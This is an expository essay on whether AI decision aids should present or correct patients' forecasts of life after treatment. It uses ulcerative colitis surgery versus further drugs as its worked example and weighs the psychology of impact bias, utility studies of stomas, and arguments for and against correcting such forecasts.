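# Should AI decision aids correct patients' forecasts of life after treatment?

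## Treatment choices and the forecasts they depend on

Choosing a medical treatment often means predicting what life will feel like afterwards. A patient considering dialysis or an amputation has to imagine living with it, usually without any relevant experience. People who do live with such conditions tend to report better lives than outsiders expect, and psychologists, philosophers and disability scholars have argued for decades about how to interpret this. An AI decision aid is software that uses a predictive model or a language model to help patients choose between treatments, and it could show them this research while they are deciding. Whether it should is both an ethical question about influencing other people's decisions and an empirical question about how inaccurate patients' predictions are and whether information improves them.

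### Drugs or a stoma

Ulcerative colitis is a chronic inflammation of the colon and rectum that causes bleeding, pain and urgent diarrhoea, often in flares. It usually begins in the teens or twenties. Suppose a 28-year-old has severe colitis and two of the newer "advanced" drugs have failed. A third is available, and a surgeon has offered to remove the colon and rectum. After surgery, the small intestine would permanently empty through an opening in the abdomen (a stoma) into a bag on the skin. This is not an emergency, so the patient has some weeks to decide.

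*Ileostomy or Ileal Pouch Anal Anastomosis*, a review of the surgical options, reports that up to 30% of people with ulcerative colitis eventually need surgery, and that most are eligible for either a permanent stoma or a pouch. The surgeon makes the pouch from the end of the small intestine and joins it to the anus. The patient here has ruled out the pouch because it can involve extra operations, so the remaining choices are more drugs or a permanent stoma.

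Some of the forecasts a patient needs are medical probabilities. The chance that a drug will work falls with each one that has already failed, according to the registry entry for a Swedish study of this choice, republished by the clinical-trials website Syfrah (2026). In *Temporal Trends in Medical and Surgical Management of Ulcerative Colitis in England*, Couch, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found that 1.58% of patients died within 90 days of an elective operation and 4.21% within 90 days of an emergency one. The difference matters because a patient who puts off elective surgery can end up needing an emergency operation. In *ECCO Guidelines on Therapeutics in Ulcerative Colitis*, the European specialists' guidance on surgery, Adamina, Kienle and colleagues (2026) recommend operating once the best available drug treatment has failed. However, they rate the evidence that planned surgery leads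 to better outcomes at only level 4 on a five-level scale, where level 1 is the strongest.

The risk of losing the colon varies with how sick patients are and with where and when they are treated. Adamina and colleagues estimate that around 10% of patients lose their colon within five years of diagnosis. For patients sick enough to need intravenous steroids in hospital, the American Gastroenterological Association's *Colectomy risk high after ulcerative colitis hospitalization* gives a figure of about 20% within a year, based on the records of 9,716 American patients. The European guideline describes removal rates as largely unchanged despite better drugs, but Couch and colleagues found a decline in England. In Edinburgh, the rate has fallen by more than 80% since 2004, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Novel therapies curb surgery for ulcerative colitis*. A predictive model built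 on Edinburgh's records from the early 2000s would badly overstate the risk for a patient there now.

Still, better records can settle them. The rest of the choice depends on how the patient will react to life with a stoma. They have to predict whether the bag will disgust them and for how long, whether they will undress in front of a new partner, and how much relief they will get from sleeping through the night and no longer planning each journey around toilets. Even if they know the probability that a bag will leak in a given month, which is a medical fact, they must still forecast how bad a leak at work would feel. They also know from experience what failing drugs are like, but can only imagine living with the stoma.

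Adamina and colleagues write that patients often delay accepting an operation because they fear a stoma, worry about body image, sexuality, work and social life, or feel that surgery means failure. They also report that quality of life appears similar for people with a pouch and people with a permanent stoma. That is some comfort to a patient who has already decided on surgery, but it doesn't show how life after surgery compares with life without it.

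Little research compares drugs with surgery. Christensen, Lundekvam and Schultz (2024), in *Quality of life and disability after surgical vs medical treatment*, searched 2,934 publications and found five studies that made the comparison. In one of them, from Portugal, only four of the 63 surgical patients had an ileostomy, the kind of stoma at issue here. The Swedish study at the Karolinska University Hospital should help. The plan is to enrol 500 patients after at least two advanced drugs have failed, and to measure their quality of life six months after they start a new drug or have the operation. The last of those measurements are due at the end of 2028. But the patients choose their own treatment, so those who end up with stomas will be people who were willing to have one.

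### Sharing the decision

Clinicians in many countries now aim for shared decision-making, in which the clinician brings medical evidence, the patient brings personal values, and they choose together. For the colitis patient, the surgeon supplies the mortality figures and the patient says how much it matters to be free of hospital appointments. Many patients want this. Lee, Folan and colleagues (2023) wrote to people with colitis at two British hospitals for *A survey of patient informational preferences*. Of the 101 who replied, 42.6% wanted to share the decision equally, and another 35.6% wanted to make it themselves after hearing from a doctor or nurse. Only about a fifth of those approached replied, so patients who most want a say may be overrepresented.

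A decision aid prepares a patient for such a choice by setting out the options, their likely outcomes and what matters to the patient. It need not involve AI. Crohn's and Colitis UK's *Deciding between medicines or surgery in Ulcerative Colitis* describes an illustrated booklet that Professor Alan Lobo's team in Sheffield developed for this decision. The booklet covers the risks and benefits of continuing drugs, of a stoma and of a pouch. After testing a draft with patients, the team added space for people to write down their thoughts and feelings.

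Patients want more than statistics from such an aid. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 80.2% preferred information in the form of patient stories, and the same share wanted plenty of facts. A story from someone who has lived with a stoma for ten years is unsystematic evidence about how people adjust, and the European guideline recommends that people facing surgery talk with other patients. The idea of telling patients how others have fared therefore predates AI, but software could change who gets the information and how closely it is tailored to the fear a particular patient has expressed.

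### Forecasts, adaptation and the disability paradox

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how a future state or event will make them feel, such as "I would be miserable with a bag" or "I would be glad to have my evenings back". The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert coined the term "affective forecasting".

Such forecasts can be distorted by impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strong or how lasting a future feeling will be. The colitis patient may expect to feel disgust every morning for life when the feeling would fade within a year. Psychologists dispute how large the bias usually is. One cause is the focusing illusion, in which a person exaggerates the effect of one change on a whole life by attending only to what changes. The patient imagining life with a stoma thinks about the stoma and leaves out the friends, the job and the dinners that would go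 on much as before.

Forecasters may also overlook adaptation, the ways people adjust to a lasting change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), these include developing new skills, changing one's goals and the people one compares oneself with, and getting used to unpleasant experiences. A person with a stoma might learn to change the bag quickly, give up one sport for another, compare their life now with their last bad flare instead of with the lives of healthy friends, and stop noticing the bag for hours at a time. A new skill makes life better on almost any view of what a good life is. Whether giving up an old goal does so is more contentious, because a person can become more satisfied while having less of what they once valued.

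The gap between the quality of life that people with disabilities report and what others predict for them is called the disability paradox, after the title of a paper by the social scientists Albrecht and Devlieger (1999). They asked why many people with serious and persistent disabilities describe their quality of life as good or excellent when most outside observers think their daily existence undesirable. In semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but let people answer in their own words, they spoke with 153 people with disabilities. Of the respondents with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% reported an excellent or good quality of life. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded from the interviews that quality of life, whether people rated it highly or poorly, depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on harmonious relationships with other people and the surrounding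 world.

The study named the puzzle and proposed an explanation, but it gives no estimate for stomas, and 54.3% is a modest majority. Within a year, Koch (2000) objected to the name in a commentary titled *The illusion of paradox*, arguing that there is a paradox only if one starts from the outsider's expectation. Later research broadly supports a weaker version of the finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, who found strong support for the claim that most people with disabilities lead good lives, but also that in most studies they rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and much lower with certain disabilities. An aid that told the colitis patient "people with disabilities are just as happy as everyone else" would be giving false information.

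Bad forecasting may not explain the whole gap. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a psychology article on the paradox and health care decisions, concludes that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict how illness and disability would affect them. The colitis patient doesn't fit neatly into either group, being already ill but new to stomas.

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably moves people towards one option while leaving all options open. If a decision aid opens with a film of a cheerful swimmer with a stoma, and more patients then choose surgery, the film is a nudge, since patients can still stay on drugs. Paternalism is interfering with or influencing a person's choice for their own good, without regard to their own judgement of that good. A designer acts paternalistically if they think colitis patients wait too long for surgery and so leave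 out accounts from people who regret their stomas. It is harder to say whether plain, balanced information about adaptation can also amount to steering, and philosophers have proposed several tests.

### Three kinds of AI decision aid

"AI decision aid" covers quite different arrangements, and a rule that suits one may be unworkable in another.

The aid most similar to the Sheffield booklet is a structured one with a predictive model. The patient or a nurse enters facts such as blood results and previous drugs, and the model estimates, for example, the patient's chance of needing emergency surgery within a year. Adamina and colleagues name some signs such a model could use: high C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), low albumin (a blood protein), and disease that steroids no longer control. People write the surrounding text in advance, so a committee of doctors and patients can check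 every sentence about life with a stoma before the aid goes into use.

A general chatbot that the patient consults alone, by contrast, composes each answer in response to what the patient types, and nobody reviews the answer before the patient sees it. The patient may ask about survival rates or about dating with a stoma, at any hour. No clinician has to be present or know that the conversation took place.

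When the software advises the clinician, the patient may never see its output. It might draft the surgeon's talking points or flag that this patient seems unusually frightened of a stoma. The patient then hears any evidence about adaptation from the surgeon, whose authority gives it weight and who can also leave it out.

Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of how patients use chatbots over the course of an illness in *More than Decision Support*. They followed 25 patients in China, with conditions ranging from migraine and fractures to diabetes and cancer, for four weeks. The patients used whichever language models they liked, mostly Chinese ones such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and kept diaries and then gave interviews. Of the 587 diary entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only a language model, 80 both a model and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician.

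Several of these patients faced decisions much like the colitis patient's. A woman with thyroid cancer had a chatbot compare three operations and wrote that the answer gave her "important reference points for choosing my surgical plan". Another woman's doctor told her that she must book uterine surgery that day or lose the bed, but she held off to discuss it with her family and the chatbot. Others asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a doctor's recommendation and felt surer when its answer matched the doctor's.

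All 25 participants also described getting emotional support from the chatbots, and more than half of the daily entries mentioned it. Often the information itself calmed them. One patient about to have a general anaesthetic felt calmer after a chatbot had explained the preparations, the risks and the recovery. Cao and colleagues warn of what they call misplaced calm, where a gentle and thorough answer reassures someone who ought to be worried. Evidence about adaptation is reassuring almost by its nature, and chatbots would be giving it to patients who already look to them for reassurance and may not check what they are told.

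The study is a limited guide to ordinary behaviour. The researchers recruited people who already used language models, and paid them $1.50 for each entry that recorded a consultation and nothing for days without one, so we cannot tell from the 478 entries how often patients would consult a chatbot unprompted. The participants were mostly young women with degrees, in a health system where hospital appointments can last a few minutes, and none had colitis. The team worked from diaries and did not analyse the conversations word for word, so it would take experiments on the models themselves to measure what chatbots tell patients about life after an operation.

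### What an aid could do with the evidence

A competent adult must choose between medically acceptable treatments, and the choice depends partly on their forecast of how life would feel afterwards. Research suggests that people living with the condition the patient fears usually report better lives than others expect. The question is what an AI decision aid should do with that research.

The aid could leave out adaptation altogether. The colitis patient would read about death rates, complications, side effects and the practicalities of a stoma, and would form their own picture of living with one. Or the aid could give the evidence in full, but only to patients who ask whether people get used to a stoma. The drawback is that someone who is certain that life with a stoma would be unbearable may see no reason to ask.

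A third policy is to present the evidence to everyone, next to the mortality figures. Patients might read that most people with lasting disabilities report a good quality of life, that their ratings are on average somewhat lower than other people's, and that some do badly. This evidence is about groups, and patients would judge for themselves how far it applies to them.

The most forceful policy is to tell a patient that their forecast is probably wrong. Suppose a patient types that they would never leave the house again with a stoma bag. The aid replies that people in this position usually overestimate how bad life will be, and that this patient is probably doing the same. This claim about one person needs much more support: evidence about stomas in particular, evidence that the patient's fear concerns the same thing the researchers measured, and some reason to think that this patient will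 fare as most people do. The last is needed because nearly half of the people with moderate to serious disabilities whom Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed did not describe their quality of life as good or excellent.

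## The case for correcting mistaken forecasts

Hardly anyone disputes that patients should know the likely results of a treatment before accepting or refusing it. If the colitis patient wrongly believed that one in three people die during the operation, any decent surgeon would correct her, and nobody would call that steering her choice. Supporters of correction think a surgeon or an AI decision aid should treat the belief "I would be miserable with a bag" in much the same way.

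### From informed consent to informed forecasts

The argument begins with the claim that an informed choice requires true beliefs about outcomes. People who invoke "respect for autonomy" often conflate a duty to leave people's choices alone with a duty to help them choose. *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics*, an article on consent to genetic testing, separates the two and argues that the duty to help provides most of the justification for informed consent. An aid that gives no information about life with a stoma leaves the patient's choice alone, but it may not help them much in making it.

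Supporters point out that how life will feel after treatment is itself an outcome, and often the one that matters most to the patient. *Misimagining the Unimaginable* starts from the premise that good decisions often require accurately predicting how one will feel. Practical facts about the condition may not be enough to make that prediction accurate. Gornick and Zikmund-Fisher (2019) observe in *What Clinical Ethics Can Learn From Decision Science* that people can correctly anticipate what a health state will be like and still fail to appreciate how it will affect their lives or feelings.

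The next claim is that these beliefs are wrong in a predictable direction. If patients were as likely to be too hopeful as too gloomy, research on other people would give an aid no reason to push a forecast either way. The claim rests on impact bias, which Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2005) traces partly to people's failure to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened. Desmond, Brubaker and Ellner (2013), in *Decision-making strategies*, add that people tend to be too optimistic about whether bad things will happen to them and too pessimistic about how well they would cope. They cite a study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), while healthy people imagining dialysis guessed 0.39.

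Patients who are already ill can make similar mistakes. *Toward a Conceptual Model of Affective Predictions in Palliative Care* (Ellis, Barnato and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 articles on cancer care. In one study, patients most feared nausea, vomiting, hair loss and loss of appetite before treatment, but on average they feared all four much less once treatment had begun. The size of such errors among people making real treatment choices is disputed, but supporters of correction need only a consistent tendency to make their case.

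If the tendency exists, an aid can offer reports from people who live with the condition, which are a better guide than the patient's guess. *A scoping review of the qualitative literature*, which covers stomas for inflammatory bowel disease, reports that quality of life after the operation is often high, especially when surgery brings the disease into remission, although it varies with many personal and social factors. This generalisation is loose, but it is probably more informative than what a frightened 28-year-old can work out alone. Trials can test whether reading it improves patients' forecasts.

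Finally, supporters argue that leaving the evidence out is not neutral, because patients will then rely on the forecast they already have, perhaps from a bad night in hospital or an online forum. On this view, a designer who knows of a common error and doesn't correct it shares some responsibility for the choices that result.

By the same reasoning, an aid must also correct overly hopeful forecasts. *Divergent directions of bias*, a paper on forecasting in younger and older adults, gives the example of kidney patients who focus on how well each kind of dialysis works and underestimate the tedium and disruption of years of sessions. A colitis patient might likewise expect the operation to restore the life they had at eighteen. If the aid corrected only patients' fears of surgery, it would in effect be recommending surgery.

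The comparison with the death rate is imperfect, because a surgeon can quote the correct death rate but nobody can look up how a particular patient will feel in five years. The argument therefore supports showing everyone the evidence more strongly than it supports correcting individual patients.

### Conversations about coping

Jodi Halpern and Robert Arnold, two physicians who write on medical ethics, brought this research to clinicians in *Affective Forecasting: An Unrecognized Challenge in Making Serious Health Decisions* (2008). They named three mechanisms that could distort a patient's forecast.

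Focalism is the narrow attention behind the focusing illusion. For example, a colitis patient pictures the stoma bag and forgets about their Thursday football. Immune neglect is overlooking one's psychological "immune system", or ability to cope. When people predict how a misfortune will affect them, they tend not to consider that they will make jokes, find explanations, ask friends for help and solve practical problems. The last mechanism is a failure to foresee changes in what one values. Someone who now cares a lot about looking good on a beach may care less about it at 35, with or without a stoma.

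Halpern and Arnold recommended that clinicians explore these expectations with patients. A surgeon might ask the colitis patient what an ordinary Tuesday with a stoma would involve from morning to night, which would remind the patient of the parts of life that would stay the same. The surgeon might also ask how the patient got through the first year of colitis, and whether being ill has already changed what matters to them. Much of the evidence in such a conversation comes from the patient's own past, which avoids some of the difficulty of applying group averages to one person.

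Timing also affects how useful the conversation is. Ellis and colleagues describe a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people in an intense emotional state struggle to imagine how they will think once it has passed. Patients who have just had bad news may therefore make decisions they later regret. Remedies in the articles they reviewed include a cooling-off period before anyone discusses treatment options, and early talks with a patient navigator, who could describe how others with a similar prognosis had experienced their care. The colitis patient has some weeks to decide, so both are feasible.

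An AI aid could ask many of the same questions. A structured aid could print them with space for answers, and a chatbot could ask follow-up questions when no surgeon is available. But Halpern and Arnold were writing for clinicians, who can see when a patient has become too upset to go on. They also acknowledged that no research had directly examined how accurately patients foresee their own well-being when making serious health decisions, and they drew mainly on psychology from outside medicine.

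Changes in values are harder to discuss than the other two mechanisms. A patient who has forgotten about their football will usually be glad of the reminder, but one who learns that they will probably stop minding the loss of something they love may find this no comfort, and may even count it as a further loss. Ellis and colleagues found several articles reporting that patients' values and goals shift as an illness progresses, so the prediction may well be accurate, but that doesn't mean the patient should choose now by the values they will hold later.

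### Mistaken forecasts and the capacity to refuse

Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain went further in *Affective Forecasting and Its Implications for Medical Ethics* (2008), arguing that the bias can impair a decision badly enough to bear on whether the patient has the capacity to make it, and therefore on how far clinicians should accept a refusal.

Capacity is a person's ability to make a particular medical decision. Clinicians usually assess whether the patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to them, reason with it and communicate a choice. A mistaken forecast might impair appreciation. For example, a patient with a gangrenous foot might be able to repeat everything the surgeon has said about amputation, including that they will die without it, but refuse because they are certain they could never enjoy anything again. If most such patients do come to enjoy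 their lives after amputation, this patient understands the facts about the operation but seems not to grasp what it would mean for them. Someone persuaded by Rhodes and Strain would hesitate to take that refusal as final.

However, the psychological research found these errors in ordinary volunteers. If such errors were enough to remove capacity, most people, including patients who agree with their doctors, would lack it for most important decisions. Nobody proposes to question the capacity of someone who accepts surgery because of an overly optimistic forecast. The philosopher Nada Gligorov has published a reply disputing Rhodes and Strain's conclusions.

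A narrower version of their view is easier to defend. Many ethicists think clinicians should examine a decision more closely when its consequences are grave and irreversible. If a patient refuses a life-saving amputation because of a fixed, false belief about life afterward, the surgeon could reasonably talk with them again before accepting the refusal. The colitis patient, by contrast, is choosing between two medically acceptable treatments and can change their mind about surgery later. Their gloomy forecast is a reason for the surgeon to talk with them, but hardly a reason to doubt their capacity to decide. Software that advises the surgeon could blur this distinction by flagging the patient's reluctance as "probable forecasting error", which might lead the surgeon to discount a refusal on the basis of a few typed sentences.

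### Putting numbers on a stoma

A forecasting error matters only if it is large enough to change the decision. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues studied this in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?* (1990), using the example of a colostomy, a stoma that surgeons make from the large intestine, often for rectal cancer. They wrote a description of life with a colostomy and asked five groups to rate it. Two groups had been treated for rectal cancer, one with surgery that left them with colostomies and the other with radiotherapy that did not. The other three were a group of specialist doctors and two groups of healthy people.

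One of their methods, the standard gamble, asks people to choose between living in a certain state for good and taking a gamble that will either restore full health or kill them. The rating, or "utility", is the chance of full health at which they can't decide between the two. According to Desmond and colleagues, people in the study without a colostomy rated living with one at about 0.80, while people who had one rated it at about 0.92. A rating of 0.80 means accepting up to a 20% chance of death to avoid living with a colostomy, and 0.92 means accepting up to 8%.

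The specialist doctors also gave significantly higher ratings than the patients without colostomies. This is some evidence that people with colostomies were not just making the best of their situation, because the doctors had no need to do so. However, the doctors may have wanted to think well of an operation they recommended.

Suppose the colitis patient rates life on drugs at 0.85. They should refuse surgery if they rate life with a stoma at 0.80, but accept if they rate it at 0.92. Boyd and colleagues similarly found, in a simplified calculation comparing surgery and radiotherapy for rectal cancer, that the expected value of each treatment depended substantially on whose ratings they used.

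The calculation so far leaves out the operation itself and the time it takes to adjust. In *Associations Between Ostomy Creation and Health-Related Quality of Life*, a study of people with colorectal cancer, patients with stomas reported significantly poorer quality of life than patients without them one month after surgery, and their physical functioning was still worse at up to twelve months. *Patient-Reported Trajectories After Intestinal Stoma Formation* notes that different parts of life may recover at different rates, so there may be no single moment of recovery.

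The table uses an assumed rating of only 0.60 for the first year with a stoma and the 1.58% death rate that Couch and colleagues found in England within 90 days of elective surgery. A 28-year-old's risk is probably lower than that average. Each rating is multiplied by the years spent in that state, over ten years, and any death is treated as happening at the start.

| Assumptions about surgery | Surgery | Drugs at 0.85 | Higher total |
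|---|---|---|---|
| Stoma rated 0.80 throughout | 8.00 | 8.50 | Drugs |
| Stoma rated 0.92 throughout | 9.20 | 8.50 | Surgery |
| First year 0.60, then 0.92 | 8.88 | 8.50 | Surgery |
| The same, with a 1.58% risk of death | 8.74 | 8.50 | Surgery |

Surgery still comes out ahead over ten years, but by 0.24 instead of 0.70. Under the assumptions in the last row, surgery does not overtake drugs until the sixth year. A patient with a wedding next summer or a degree to finish might reasonably give the early years extra weight.

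The bad first year also casts doubt on the idea that 0.80 is just a mistake. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, a paper on methods for rating health, suggests that people who read about a condition such as blindness may rate it lower because they are responding to the prospect of going blind, not to being blind for a long time. The colitis patient would have to go through the transition to life with a stoma, which people with long-established stomas have behind them. An aid that simply replaced 0.80 with 0.92 would account for the long-term experience missing from the patient's forecast but leave out the transition.

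The decision also depends heavily on the 0.85 rating for life on drugs. With these two stoma ratings, and before counting any surgical risk, the correction changes the decision only if life on drugs is rated between 0.80 and 0.92. *Identifying Health Economic Considerations to Include in the Research Protocol*, a literature review for a trial, reports questionnaire scores for people with ulcerative colitis who had not had surgery: 0.91 in remission, 0.80 with mild disease, 0.68 with moderate disease and 0.45 with severe disease. These scores come from a different method, so they should not go straight into the table. But they suggest that a patient whose drugs have failed badly might have good reason to choose surgery even on the gloomy forecast. A new drug that brought lasting remission could make staying on drugs the better choice even on the hopeful forecast.

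The colostomy ratings may also be a poor guide to colitis. *Perceived and Actual Quality of Life With Ulcerative Colitis* (2011) surveyed 450 people at a referral centre and based its ratings on how much of their remaining life they would give up for full health. Colitis patients who still had their colons rated a description of life after the operation at 0.91, and patients who had had the operation rated the same description at 0.92, so there was almost nothing to correct. When the patients rated their own health instead, the median was 0.96 among those who had not had surgery and 0.92 among those who had. With those figures, the calculation favours staying on drugs.

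That result may not hold for a patient with severe colitis and two failed drugs, who could be much sicker than the typical patient in the survey. But it is a serious objection to building Boyd's figures into an aid for this decision. Those figures show that a forecasting error could change a choice between treatments, but not that colitis patients make an error that large.

The sum also leaves out complications and further operations, and it assumes that a drug will keep working equally well for ten years, although this patient's last two drugs did not. It treats the options as equally reversible, although removing the colon is permanent and a patient who tries the drug first can still have surgery later, perhaps as a riskier emergency.

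### When information should change a choice

Gornick and Zikmund-Fisher offer a way to judge whether a correction has worked. They were writing about ethics consultations in hospitals, but their account suits decision aids well. They argue that good decisions involve identifying all the options, learning about the possible outcomes, considering what those outcomes would mean for this particular person, and taking that person's values into account. The aim is a "values-congruent" choice, one that fits those values. Someone who most wants to avoid pain but picks a painful treatment when a gentler one was available has probably misunderstood something, and Gornick and Zikmund-Fisher regard the result as a clinical and ethical problem.

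On this account, information should change a choice when it corrects a misunderstanding that kept the patient from choosing according to their own values. Suppose the colitis patient cares most about travelling and refuses surgery because they think a stoma would keep them at home. Learning that many people travel with one may well change their mind, and it should. Another patient may already know this and refuse because keeping their body intact matters more to them than travel. Evidence about adaptation gives that patient no reason to choose differently, and an aid that kept presenting it would be treating their values as a mistake.

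A change of mind after reading does not prove that the information helped. Gornick and Zikmund-Fisher stress that although people's values are fairly stable, they form their preferences when they decide, and the presentation affects what they prefer. Patients can choose differently depending on whether they see the same figures as chances of survival or of death. If more colitis patients chose surgery after using an aid, its designers would still have to find out whether those patients understood the options better or had only responded to the wording.

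Supporters can accept all this because their argument is about what the patient knows. Desmond and colleagues define a person's best interest as the decision that person would make after careful thought and with a full understanding of the information, which leaves the weighing to the patient. Gornick and Zikmund-Fisher likewise say that the patient's perspective, not the clinician's, should determine how good or bad an outcome is for them. They allow that some values may deserve less deference because they conflict with other important ethical values, but preferring another drug to a stoma hardly raises such a conflict. If the colitis patient reads the evidence, talks to someone who has had a stoma for years and still chooses the third drug, the argument for correction gives nobody grounds to keep pressing them.

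## The case for leaving the weighing to the patient

A patient can believe all the evidence about adaptation and still refuse a stoma without making a mistake. Opponents of correction argue that a forecast of how life will feel is only one of the things a patient weighs, and that neither a surgeon nor a software designer has any special standing to decide how much it should count. This argument doesn't depend on patients forecasting well.

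### A bias that everyone shares

Rhodes and Strain had suggested that impact bias might justify "some degree of paternalism". Nada Gligorov replied in 2009 with *Reconsidering the Impact of Affective Forecasting*, published in the same journal, the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*. She accepts most of the psychology. She agrees that people overestimate how bad illness will be, and she thinks doctors who know this will communicate better. But she denies that a biased forecast makes someone unfit to decide.

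Gligorov goes through the usual tests of capacity and argues that impact bias doesn't stop patients from understanding their options or communicating a choice. She limits the test of appreciation to medical information, so a colitis patient passes if they grasp that surgery would remove their own colon. The bias could matter only when patients give their reasons, because those reasons may rest on a wrong prediction. But a patient who says "I want to keep my body as it is, so I'll try another drug" is reasoning from values they have long held. If those values are a poor guide to happiness, the same is true of nearly everyone else's.

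Unbiased reasoning is also hard to define. People usually judge whether someone's thinking is disordered by comparing it with other people's. If most people overestimate the misery of illness, a patient who does so is thinking normally by that standard, and anyone who calls this a distortion needs an idealised standard that hardly anybody meets.

Rhodes and Strain thought paternalism could restore a patient's autonomy. Gligorov agrees that treatment sometimes does this, since a depressed patient who refuses an operation may well choose differently once the depression lifts. But she argues that impact bias is a permanent feature of human psychology, so overriding a refusal based on it wouldn't return the patient to an earlier, clearer judgement. People who have recovered from one misfortune still overestimate how badly the next will affect them, partly because they forget how they felt. She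 cites a review by Christianson and Safer, who found no published study in which a group of people accurately recalled how strong or frequent their previously recorded emotions had been.

This is a good argument against overriding patients but a much weaker one against informing them. Gligorov herself thinks the bias mainly affects people's predictions about their own feelings. A doctor who has watched many patients recover can predict from what usually happened to them, and the patient could then rely on the doctor's prediction. Someone looking at an optical illusion may never learn to see the two lines as equal, but they can still measure the lines and accept the result. Likewise, the colitis patient might still imagine the bag with horror while accepting that most people get used to one.

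Gligorov's narrow reading of appreciation is also open to dispute. She stipulates the limit without arguing for it, and readers will not accept it if they think a patient must grasp what life after an amputation would be like as well as the medical facts.

People recover from bad events partly by playing down what they have lost, and Gligorov suggests in a footnote that this works only while they are unaware of doing it. If so, an aid that explained the process in detail might make it harder for patients to console themselves this way. Gligorov doesn't test this, and plenty of adaptation, such as learning to change a stoma bag quickly, should still work when patients are aware of it. Still, it is a reason for an aid to describe how people live with a stoma without explaining how they rationalise their losses.

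### What people with colostomies would give up

Gligorov reads the research as showing a gap between what people value and what makes them happy. Supporters of correction tend to treat that gap as an error, but people may also value things other than happiness. Some of the best support for this idea comes from surveys of people with colostomies.

In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 195 patients by post. Of these, 95 had colostomies and 100 had had theirs reversed, which restored normal bowel function. The researchers also surveyed 567 members of the public over the internet. They asked about current quality of life and used the time trade-off, which measures how bad a condition is by how much life a person would give up to escape it.

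Two members of the team, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe how they put the question to colostomy patients. The patients imagined that they had ten years, or 120 months, left to live. They then said how many of those months they would give up in order to live out the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18 months, which converts to a utility as follows:

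(120 − 18) ÷ 120 = 0.85

Loewenstein and Ubel also list colostomy among the conditions after which people soon return to near-normal happiness. So patients whose moods were much like other people's would still have given up 15% of their remaining lives to get rid of the stoma. If they cared only about how they felt, this would be a bad trade, because they would lose a year and a half of fairly happy life out of every ten for a small improvement in the rest.

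The former patients in the survey by Smith and colleagues valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, at about the level the public gave it. *Systematic review of health state utility values*, which collects such ratings for research on bowel cancer, reports a difference of 0.20 between the two groups of patients on the usual scale from death to full health. Over ten years, that is equivalent to another 24 months of life. Supporters of correction can't dismiss the former patients as outsiders, because they have lived with a stoma.

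Ratings like these would change the earlier calculation for the colitis patient, in which life on drugs scored 0.85. If life with a stoma also scores 0.85, the two options are equal before counting any surgical risk. If it scores 0.20 lower, at 0.65, the drugs are better by the equivalent of two healthy years out of ten. An aid that relied on experienced patients to correct the forecast would therefore have to specify which experienced patients.

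### Why former patients might rate it lower

Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients did not remember how their days with a colostomy had felt, and may instead have relied on a theory of what a colostomy does to someone's life. That would explain why their answers resembled the public's, and it fits other research on recall. If so, their ratings were guesses about the past, with little more authority than a healthy person's prediction of life with a colostomy.

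However, former patients have an advantage over current patients because they know what it is like to have normal bowels again. Anyone answering a time trade-off question about their own illness has to imagine full health, and *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that this may be as hard for someone who has been ill for years as imagining illness is for a healthy person. So current patients may have undervalued the health they would regain.

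It is also possible that neither group is wrong. *It must be awful for them*, a study of how perspective affects health ratings, applies prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. A former patient with normal bowels sees a colostomy as a loss, while a current patient starts from life with the colostomy and sees normal bowels as a gain. Two people could agree on every fact about living with a colostomy and still rate it differently because their reference points differ.

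Or perhaps the former patients really did have a worse time. Their colostomies were reversible, and people may adjust less well to a condition they expect to leave behind. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 people with new stomas, 41 reversible and 30 permanent, for six months after they left hospital. On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), the permanent group's rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89, while the reversible group's fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Life satisfaction followed a similar pattern. The groups didn't differ in how much trouble they had with leaks and other symptoms. The researchers suggest that people who expect a reversal may put off adjusting, or keep comparing their lives with the one they hope to get back.

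The study was small, and only 45 people returned the six-month survey. Some of the others had died or become too ill, so the remaining patients were healthier than usual. The decline in the reversible group was also too small to rule out chance. But the difference between the groups remained when the researchers counted only people who had answered at both the beginning and the end. For the colitis patient, whose stoma would be permanent, people with permanent stomas are probably a better guide than people who later had theirs reversed.

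None of these explanations accounts for the current patients' answers. These patients were living with a colostomy, so they didn't have to remember what it was like, and they would still have traded 18 months of life to be rid of it.

Supporters of correction can answer that this trade was based on a bad forecast. People overestimate how much good events will affect their happiness, as well as bad ones, and these patients may well have made the trade partly because they exaggerated how much happier they would be with normal bowels. The time trade-off measures how much someone would sacrifice, but not why, so the 18 months aren't proof that these patients cared about something besides happiness. To find out, researchers would have to ask them whether they would still make the trade if it left their mood unchanged.

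### How a life feels and what one would trade for it

Economists call these two ways of valuing a condition experience utility and decision utility. Experience utility is the pleasure and pain of each moment, an idea that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived from Jeremy Bentham. Researchers can measure it by asking people at random times of day how they feel, or by having them go through the previous day episode by episode. Decision utility is how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, as shown by what they choose or would give up.

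Ratings from people who have a condition can be mistaken for experience utility. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* stresses that a patient who values their own health with a time trade-off or a standard gamble is still choosing between imagined futures. Boyd's figure of 0.92 for people with colostomies therefore shows how much risk they would accept to escape the colostomy, not how their days felt. An aid that presented it as a record of their experience would mislead patients.

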